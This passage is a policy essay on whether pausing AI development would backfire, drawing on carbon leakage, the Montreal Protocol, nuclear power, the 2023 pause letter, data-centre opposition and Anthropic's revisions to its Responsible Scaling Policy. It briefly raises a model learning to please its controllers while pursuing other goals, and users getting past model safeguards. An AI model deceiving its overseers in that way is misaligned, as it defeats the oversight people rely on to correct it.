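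Opponents of restraint can fairly answer that subsidies and purchase guarantees are not restraint. German households paid a surcharge on their bills, but nobody told them to use less electricity. That probably explains why the policies lasted. But Europe also restrained emissions directly. In 2005 the EU began to limit total emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and made companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne. This emissions trading system covers about 40% of the EU's emissions. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, concludes that it has reduced emissions with limited economic disruption, although governments are under pressure to soften European climate policy and have already postponed carbon pricing for road transport and buildings.

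### Carbon leakage

The emissions trading system is also where the backfire claim meets the most data. It raises costs for a European steelmaker and leaves many foreign competitors alone, so production might move to countries with weaker rules. Economists call the result carbon leakage. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines it as a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

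If a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 million as a result, the leakage rate is 27% and the world total falls by 73 million. The policy increases total emissions only if the rate exceeds 100%.

The carbon leakage rate measures harm directly, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. It therefore reflects how dirty the foreign producers are. If 60% of Europe's lost steel production moved to foreign steelworks that emitted 1.75 times as much per tonne of steel, the leakage rate would be 105%. For AI, researchers could at best count the training runs or chips that moved, and would have to assess the danger separately.

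Economists tried to forecast leakage before there was much to observe. Two of the models that the IPCC reviewed put it at about 11%, one of them with a range of 5% to 15%. Later forecasts spread much wider. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected estimates from 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They then calculated what made a forecast higher or lower:

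| Difference between forecasts | Change in the leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The scheme covers a further 10% of world emissions | about 5 points lower |
| The scheme includes a border charge or a subsidy for output | about 9 points lower |
| The economists model the whole economy instead of one sector or market | about 17 points lower |

In the last row, the choice of model changes the answer more than the anti-leakage measures do, which is a reason to distrust any single forecast. But it makes sense that wider coverage reduces leakage, and the effect can be very large. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. This resembles the advantage of coordinated restraint in the race models. It also shows that coordination need not include everyone, as long as it includes the places where the activity would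 otherwise go.

Leakage can happen even if no factory moves. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. In one of the models in the IPCC's review, this mattered more than any shift in production. Similarly, if American AI companies bought fewer computer chips during a pause, the chips would get cheaper for everyone else, unless the government also restricted who could buy them or how many the factories could make.

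Studies of past data have mostly found less leakage than critics feared. The survey *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness* found no evidence of significant leakage and no widespread harm to the firms the system covers. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, also says that most such studies have found limited evidence of leakage. Companies can't easily move a steelworks, and carbon prices are only one of many things they consider when deciding where to build.

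This does not prove that leakage is harmless. Most of the studies in the survey cover 2005 to 2012, when permits were cheap and governments gave many of them away free to the industries most likely to leave. Umweltbundesamt thinks that low prices and such protective measures can explain why researchers found so little leakage. A strict rule without such protection might cause more. According to the survey, economists had also hardly studied investment, which matters most in the long run. A company may keep its old plant in Germany and build the next one in Turkey, for example. Chen and colleagues report that newer studies find investment moving out of the EU and out of the Chinese regions that ran trial carbon markets.

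Some economists dispute the reassuring result. An analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, compared industries and regions that the system covers with others that it does not. It found that the system cut EU emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, but that heavily polluting activity grew outside the EU as the regulated industries cut their emissions. This pattern fits the backfire claim, but whether the policy backfired depends on how large the increase was compared with the cut. Even at 90% leakage, the highest forecast that Chen and colleagues found, the policy would still reduce total emissions slightly.

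On balance, carbon rules adopted by only some countries have pushed some emissions abroad without increasing the global total. But these rules imposed modest costs, and AI restraint would offer far bigger rewards to whoever took over the work. Data centres are about as hard to move as steelworks, but researchers can move abroad easily, and a company that already has data centres in several countries can shift a training run between them without moving any equipment.

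To counter leakage, the EU has applied a border charge since 2026 to imports of cement, iron, steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at the price European producers pay for their permits, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign steelmaker then gains nothing in the European market from weaker rules at home. The EU is phasing out the free permits as it phases in the charge.

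The charge can't stop every kind of leakage. It doesn't help European companies that export to countries without a carbon price, and it does nothing about cheaper fuel on world markets. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. An AI law that applies to everyone who sells in a large market has a similar weakness, since a foreign developer working for its own government or army could ignore it.

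### When leakage is negative

The lowest forecast that Chen and colleagues found was a leakage rate of −8%, which means that when one country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, other countries cut theirs by 8 tonnes as a result. This can happen when a carbon price leads companies to develop cleaner methods, and companies elsewhere adopt them because they are cheaper or because customers ask for them.

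Solar power is probably the largest example, although it came more from subsidies than from carbon prices. Germany is cloudy and has about 1% of the world's population, so its own panels could never have made much difference to the climate. But its electricity customers helped pay for panels when they were expensive, and other countries later bought them cheaply. The Global Carbon Project estimates that half of the emissions the world now avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China. If the German policy were judged only by German emissions, it would look like a very expensive failure.

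People who argue that slowing AI would backfire ask what rivals would take over from a leading developer that slowed down, but they seldom consider what those rivals would no longer receive from it. If rivals depend on the leader's ideas and models, slowing the leader may slow them too, which would be negative leakage. Better safety methods could also spread, but only if adopting them had few drawbacks for rivals. Solar panels spread because they saved buyers money, whereas a precaution that makes a model slower or less useful gives developers no similar reason to adopt it.

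### The Montreal Protocol

Environmental restraint has had one nearly complete success. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within five years they had replaced this target with a ban from 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Production of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

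Giving up CFCs cost little, and did not mean giving up refrigeration, because substitutes already existed or could be developed. Makers of spray cans could switch to gases such as butane, which cost less than CFCs. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with other solvents, or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The chemical companies that stood to lose their CFC business could also expect to sell the replacements, so the industry had reasons to support the treaty as well as to oppose it.

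But the substitutes were less ready than this summary suggests. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as a treaty became a serious prospect. The company had always had the chemists to do it, but no reason to expect that customers would pay more for a new gas while the old one was legal. As with solar panels, government action created the market that made the technology worth developing.

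The negotiators also dealt with leakage. Members of the treaty could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join in the hope of attracting the industry would have had few customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. Leicht's worry that a single holdout could become a haven for AI development would have applied to CFCs too, and these measures did much to address it.

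The treaty had failures. Many of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists caught the cheating because CFCs spread through the air and can be detected thousands of kilometres away. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI agreement would need other means of verification.

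The CFC industry was also small, worth a few billion dollars a year. The treaty shows that nearly every country can stop making a profitable product, even when each would gain from letting the others stop first. Like Grace's examples, it is weaker evidence about an industry as large as AI.

### Would a pause on AI mean halting growth?

Some opponents of a pause think the comparison with degrowth will become more accurate over time. Advocates of a pause usually say they like technology and economic growth, and want an exception for one unusually dangerous product. But simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates by a factor of ten or more. Most new inventions and improvements in living standards would then come from AI, so stopping it would mean stopping nearly all growth. On this view, proposing a pause now is like proposing to pause electricity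 in 1880, because electricity was a single technology that most others came to need.

The cost could be large. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 20% a year, and a pause delays this by one year. Output at every later date would then be about 15% lower than without the pause, because the economy would always be a year behind. No country would accept a loss that large for a trivial gain in safety.

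One reply is that a pause on more capable models would leave the existing ones in use. Companies would still be learning to apply them, and today's systems may already be general enough to run many kinds of robot once engineers have solved some fairly ordinary problems. Growth might then exceed 5% a year during the pause. Defenders of the electricity comparison answer that this depends on how the pause works. If governments limited the supply of chips, they would slow robotics too, since developers train many robots in simulations that need a lot of computing power. The disagreement is partly about forecasts and partly about what "pause" means, because a cap on the largest training runs would leave much more room for growth than a cap on chips.

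The electricity comparison also depends on the growth arriving safely. If AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, the expected value of the growth is lower, and a year of delay that reduces that chance may be worth the lost growth. People who make the comparison sometimes reply that farming destroyed the world of the hunter-gatherers and what followed was still worth having, so a future that belonged mainly to digital minds could be good even if humans lost their place in it. Few people who want a pause would accept this, and evidence about growth rates can't settle it because it is a claim about values.

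In online debates among people worried about AI risk, both sides have used the parallel. Someone sympathetic to degrowth complained that the community dismisses it as impossible, then objects when outsiders dismiss a pause on AI for the same reason. The complaint about double standards seems fair. The replies mostly concern whether the two policies are worth having. These critics argue that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone, and that clean energy is reducing it without an economic contraction that could itself cost many lives. They consider AI much more likely to cause extinction, and think a pause would lower the risk.

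Another reply is that AI is still closer to the stage fossil fuels were at early in industrialisation. Billions of people now depend on abundant energy, so a sudden cut would be disastrous. If the first industrial countries had understood the danger of fossil fuels, they could have grown a little more slowly and moved to other sources sooner, at far less cost. This is a strong argument for acting early on AI, but it weakens every year. Hospitals and power grids could still manage without the next generation of models, but pension funds have already invested heavily in it.

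Degrowth would also require more people to change than a limit on frontier AI would. It would affect what almost every household in a rich country buys and how much it works. The AI limit would directly bind a handful of companies and their suppliers, and most people would keep the products they already use. That should make the AI limit easier to enforce, though those companies have more money to spend on opposition than most households do.

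### What would play the part of solar power

If restraint is easier when people have a substitute, what would the substitute for AI be? AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* approaches this question by dividing environmentalists by their view of energy. Degrowth environmentalists want people to use less energy. "Alternative energy" environmentalists want plenty of energy from sources other than fossil fuels. "Clean fossil fuel" environmentalists expect coal, oil and gas to remain important, and work on safer pipelines or carbon capture.

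AI Impacts places AI safety researchers in the clean fossil fuel group. They generally expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, to be the best route to a good future, and they try to make it less dangerous. This would explain why they go to the same parties as the people building AGI and often end up working for the same companies. Hardly anyone in AI holds the equivalent of the alternative energy group's position, which would be to want cures for disease and cheap energy without accepting that AGI is inevitable. AI Impacts would like more people to hold it, and asks whether working on disease or energy directly might be better than building AGI to do that work.

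Under this classification, safety technology is closer to a filter on a coal plant's chimney than to a solar panel, because it makes the existing product less harmful instead of replacing it. An effective filter may be enough, but it usually adds to the cost, so companies have less reason to adopt it unless a law or their customers require it.

A more literal substitute would be AI that is useful without being general or autonomous. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), written by economists and environmental researchers, some of them leading degrowth scholars, recommends something like this. Like Hickel on solar panels, they want less of one technology and more of another. They want governments and companies to favour tool-like systems that strengthen people's own abilities over agents that act by themselves. They also propose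 caps on resource use, and systems that aim for a good enough result instead of the maximum.

Solar power gives customers the same electricity as coal, but tool-like AI would have to give buyers what they want from agents, which is often a system that does a whole job without supervision. A narrow system may be as good as an agent, or better, for designing a drug or predicting the weather. But it can't replace an office worker, and much of the expected profit in AI comes from replacing workers. Agents are valuable because they can act without a human, and this is also one of the main things that makes them dangerous, whereas the carbon dioxide from coal is a by-product that adds nothing to its value for customers.

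Tool-like AI could still take over a good part of the market if the law favoured it, as German law favoured solar power when it was the worse product. Substitutes for CFCs took over faster, replacing most CFCs in rich countries within about ten years of the treaty banning them. In both cases governments could define precisely what they wanted to reduce and measure it in tonnes. To favour tool-like AI in the same way, they would first need a definition of an agent that a developer could not evade by adding a button for a human to press.

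## Campaigns to pause AI and to block data centres

Campaigners for a pause on AI once made a precise request with a deadline, so we can check how developers responded. People argue about degrowth mostly from forecasts, because no country has tried it.

### The 2023 letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Work on existing systems could continue.

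The Future of Life Institute was asking for coordinated restraint, so the claim that a pause would backfire applies only to what might have happened if some companies had agreed and others had not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responds that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up.

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first wave of signatures on the letter, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. But according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four experts whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it, and some critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do.

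No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI may not have had much to pause, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). By June, Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini models. In July, Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Companies had been hurrying since the success of ChatGPT the previous winter, and the order of events doesn't show that the letter caused any of these moves, although Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

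A year later, the letter's organiser conceded in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. This supports a modest version of the futility claim, that a public appeal with no penalty will not stop a company from training its next model. It is not evidence for or against backfire, since no company slowed down.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that he had never expected an immediate pause. In Albergotti's interview *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he described his main goal as making people feel safe to discuss whether AI should slow down, when many were afraid of being called Luddites. This account is convenient, since the request had already failed, but the discussion did happen. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep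 fears about AI. Senators held hearings, the White House got companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and Britain organised the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and ChatGPT would have alarmed some politicians even without the letter. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order among the year's advances, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Aguirre also hoped for American legislation in 2024, which Congress did not pass. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, one of the AI companies the campaigners wanted to slow down, thought the letter had done harm. He said the people who wrote it had implied that only they cared about humanity, and so lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

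### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a shorter and much stronger text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until most scientists agreed that developers would keep superintelligence safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and 134,015 had signed by August 2026.

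The new demand has no end date, so nobody can object that it would expire too soon to do any good. It also would not affect current products. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers consider a possible cause of extinction. But a company can agree with all of that and still train larger models, because nobody has defined when a model under development becomes a step towards superintelligence.

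The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed from the last figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes too far, because a person can want some regulation and still want to win the race. The institute, which sponsored the poll, was also campaigning for the position the results supported. Still, Tegmark had cited a poll in September 2023 in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, so the later result was not a sudden change.

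These majorities have not produced a pause, perhaps because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. The people who would lose most from a pause know it and can spend heavily to prevent one. The institute seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for state and federal regulation in February 2026.

### Objections from people who fear AI

The most careful arguments against a pause came from people who agreed with the letter's signatories about the danger. In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes evidence-based ways of doing good, hosted a written debate among them. Scott Alexander reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and wrote that the organisers couldn't find a participant willing to defend the letter's six-month pause as written. Many participants had signed the letter, but as a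 compromise between positions they preferred.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Her first reason was that engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they need to test it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A ban on models above GPT-4 would limit safety researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 and weaker systems. As evidence, she pointed to the years before 2020, when there were no general language models to study. She thought the theoretical work of that period achieved little and left misleading ideas that people still had to unlearn.

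Other participants defended some of the early theory. Alexander added that the few safety researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Critics also doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour proved much, because a model could learn to please the people who control it while having other goals. The feedback argument has also weakened with time. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, whereas one today would leave them with models that can do days of skilled work, and with several years of unanswered questions about them.

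Belrose's second argument is that a pause creates a compute overhang, a build-up of unused computing power. If a government bans larger training runs but lets chipmakers keep improving their chips, developers can suddenly use all of those improvements when the ban ends, and capabilities jump. Researchers then have much less time to notice a problem in one generation of models before the next arrives. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 16 after ten years.

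On the same assumption, a six-month pause produces a factor of only 1.15, so better chips are a poor reason to oppose the pause that the institute asked for. Stockpiled chips would matter more. If developers had been quadrupling the size of their largest runs every year and kept buying chips at that pace, after six months they would have enough for a run twice as large as their last.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for examples in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and progress stayed slow until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. AI Impacts suggests that such cases are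 rare because governments tend to extend temporary bans, investors and students lose interest in a banned field, and the suppliers of its main input lose a customer.

The last reason applies well to AI, because AI companies now buy so many of the most advanced chips that a pause would slow chip development too. But one reader of the analysis objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. And if overhang is rare because temporary bans seldom end, that will not reassure people who fear a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett raised that fear in the debate, citing nuclear plants and supposedly temporary moratoria that never ended.

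### Who would obey

Belrose also expected a pause to push research underground and abroad, with the least cautious researchers leaving first. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) described how careful people might stop developing AI even if nobody emigrated. If a rule has enough loopholes, people who are worried about AI respect its intention and drop out, while those who aren't worried use the loopholes. The remaining developers then make faster progress on capabilities than on protection. This is premise 2 of the backfire argument, and it explains how a law could have the same effect as a voluntary promise.

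Karnofsky worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development at once, including work on chips and algorithms, possibly for decades.

He was unsure about partial pauses. He thought he would probably support an American law against training runs larger than the largest to date, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could bound the risk. He would support it even with weak enforcement, no limits on hardware and no sign yet of an international agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He would probably oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. His position shows that a person can accept the mechanism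 behind the backfire claim and still favour one country acting first. He preferred that companies commit in advance to pause if their models reached certain levels of danger before their protections were ready.

Alexander described another way to keep careful developers in front, which he called a surgical pause. A pause helps most just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and does most harm if it lasts long enough for a rival to catch up. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years. A single leading company could do this without anyone's permission.

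The plan requires developers to know when AI is about to become dangerous and how large their lead is, and Alexander admitted that they might know neither. Zach Stein-Perlman, a participant, pointed out that the United States might also see China catching up and end the pause early, and companies would then use the accumulated compute all at once. The plan is also less useful when leads are short. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months.

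### Bostrom's list

In the same paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several repeat the objections of 2023, such as overhang, work moving to less scrupulous developers, and a brief moratorium becoming permanent. He suggests that the last could happen if leaders put off launching a superintelligence each time the date arrived, as people who mean to swim in cold water often stop at the edge and delay.

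If a pause on AI exempted national security, work could move from companies into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries might cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict when one accuses another of cheating. Enforcing a pause could require a system of control that makes governments more totalitarian. A pause could also cause a recession in which people become more hostile to one another, and it would prolong exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

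Some harms would require an actual pause, but Bostrom thinks a campaign could cause others by itself. Campaigners could lose credibility if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. They could also alert governments to AI's strategic value, radicalise some supporters, or provoke companies into playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers. The 2023 campaign partly tests the first of these harms, because it failed to bring about a pause and no catastrophe followed. Its organisers do not seem to have been discredited, since their next and more radical statement attracted about four times as many signatures and a much wider range of public figures. The other three harms are harder to check, partly because governments were competing over AI before the letter and companies have enough financial reasons to play down risks without a campaign.

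Several of the remaining items describe a pause that is incomplete or badly enforced. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to design a better one, and that a failed pause is not necessarily worse than none. The second point is fair if an unenforced rule only wastes money, but not if the work moves to more reckless developers.

Bostrom is less hostile to a pause than the list suggests. He argues from the interests of people alive now, many of whom will die of age or disease if superintelligence comes late. In his models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists but before its full release. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as a case for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

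### Grace's reply to futility

Grace had answered part of this before the letter appeared. Besides arguing that the incentives are finite, she said that coordination doesn't require a treaty among reluctant governments. People all over the world coordinate on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. They avoid other behaviour because it is stigmatised or because nobody around them does it. If building a certain kind of AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would, and countries might pass similar laws without negotiating them.

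She also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all, using a game with two players. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The best choice depends on that chance:

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
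| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace works through the case of a 50% chance of extinction, and the thresholds follow from her payoffs. Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back without being tempted to cheat. The median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance at 5% to 10%, which looks like an ordinary arms race under those payoffs. But extinction is surely worse than losing one contest, and if it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, so a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build too, and a lot depends on whether rivals can reassure each other.

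Her argument rests more on historical examples, two of which can be tested. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year, prohibited the most dangerous experiments and replaced the general halt with strict guidelines. Regulators later relaxed some of these, but the rules remain tighter than before 1974. The restraint held without a world government. But the scientists imposed the halt on themselves when there was hardly any industry with money to lose, and they could resume most of their work within about a year.

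Nuclear power is a more demanding test because large sums were at stake, yet public opposition held it back for decades. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, some countries have given up benefits worth tens of billions of dollars a year by blocking or discouraging nuclear plants. Italy banned them, and safety rules in the United States raised construction costs about tenfold. Because fewer plants were built, builders also got less practice, and nuclear plants never became cheaper the way solar panels did. Grace founded AI Impacts, so this is not an independent check on her argument, but the basic facts are not in dispute.

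It's much less clear that this made anyone safer. Countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal and gas, and air pollution from coal kills people every year, even without accidents. AI Impacts estimates that the restraint causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. The example therefore refutes the claim that restraint is futile and gives some support to the claim that it backfires, though the harm came from a dirtier substitute rather than a less careful rival.

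AI Impacts acknowledges that much of the benefit of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, went to the public rather than to the plants' builders, whereas AI companies expect to keep more of what they create. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor under construction, but they would struggle to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. Partial success in campaigns against nuclear power was still useful, because half as many reactors meant roughly half the risk of an accident. Halving the number of AI developers might achieve much less if a single system could cause a global disaster.

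### Blocking data centres

People who attend local planning meetings may have the most practical power to limit how much AI is built. A county board or city council can refuse the land, water or planning permission a company needs to build a data centre for training models. Most local opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and they seldom mention human extinction.

Campaigns to block data centres have succeeded often enough to matter. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. But $46 billion of the first total was only delayed. The other $18 billion, which opponents helped to block, is about 2% of what the six largest cloud companies were expected to spend on AI in 2026.

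Moratorium bills have done less well than objections to individual projects. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, lasting until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had local support. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, which had little chance of passing with Republicans in control.

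Developers sometimes respond to local opposition by redesigning a data centre or looking for another site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and redesigned the buildings to use air cooling. That October, Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area.

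Totals of blocked investment cannot show how often this happens, because they count only the refused projects. To calculate leakage, researchers would have to find out, for each project, whether the same company installed the same computing power elsewhere, and how much later. Delay has some value to anyone who wants more time for safety work, even if leakage eventually reaches 100%.

Moving a data centre within the United States does not usually support the backfire claim. If Microsoft builds in the next county instead, it still owns the chips, and its customers are just as careful as before. Local opposition could change which developers lead only if it delayed some much more than others or became strong enough to send construction abroad.

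When Singapore restricted new data centres, some construction moved abroad. The government stopped approving them in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and resumed in 2022 with strict limits. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had very little capacity in 2021 and within a few years became one of the largest data-centre markets in South-East Asia. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, since land and power were cheaper there. But Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore, so companies gave up little by moving. Training a model is even easier to move, because it doesn't need to happen near its users.

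## Anthropic's promise to pause and its dispute with the Pentagon

A company can limit itself without anyone's permission. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, has tried this twice. In 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but it withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Three days later, the US government cut ties with Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

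### How the promise worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to having specific safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The safeguards protected against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, because the models they would apply to were still several generations away.

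Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could protect it. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching anything, rivals would adopt similar policies, and governments might turn them into law. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade others to act. It expected to need their help because it doubted that one company could meet the highest levels alone.

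The policy always contained an exception for what competitors might do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception grew.

| Version | When Anthropic might go ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to stop |
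| 2.0 (October 2024) | If another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | In most circumstances, since the general promise to pause is gone |

The 2024 clause would also have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate. From then on, the company's promise of restraint applied only while its rivals were careful too, although many people still described it as unconditional.

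Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before it first activated ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the security had to stop. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and a few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may well be right, but a requirement doesn't constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it a week before it takes effect.

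### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. Its recommendations for the industry were much more demanding. It said developers of more capable models should make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and should protect the weights well enough to resist theft by hostile states. Anthropic had previously presented some of these as its own obligations.

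Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that the company uses only internally, if they add significantly to the risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the reports.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles Scott Alexander's surgical pause and the race model in which the leading firm waits for safety research, and it is just as hard to apply when leads are short or uncertain.

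In the other situation, all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. This lets companies coordinate without a treaty, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor. A single careless company would release Anthropic from the promise, and a careful but secretive one might too.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, without restoring the general promise. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

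### The company's reasons

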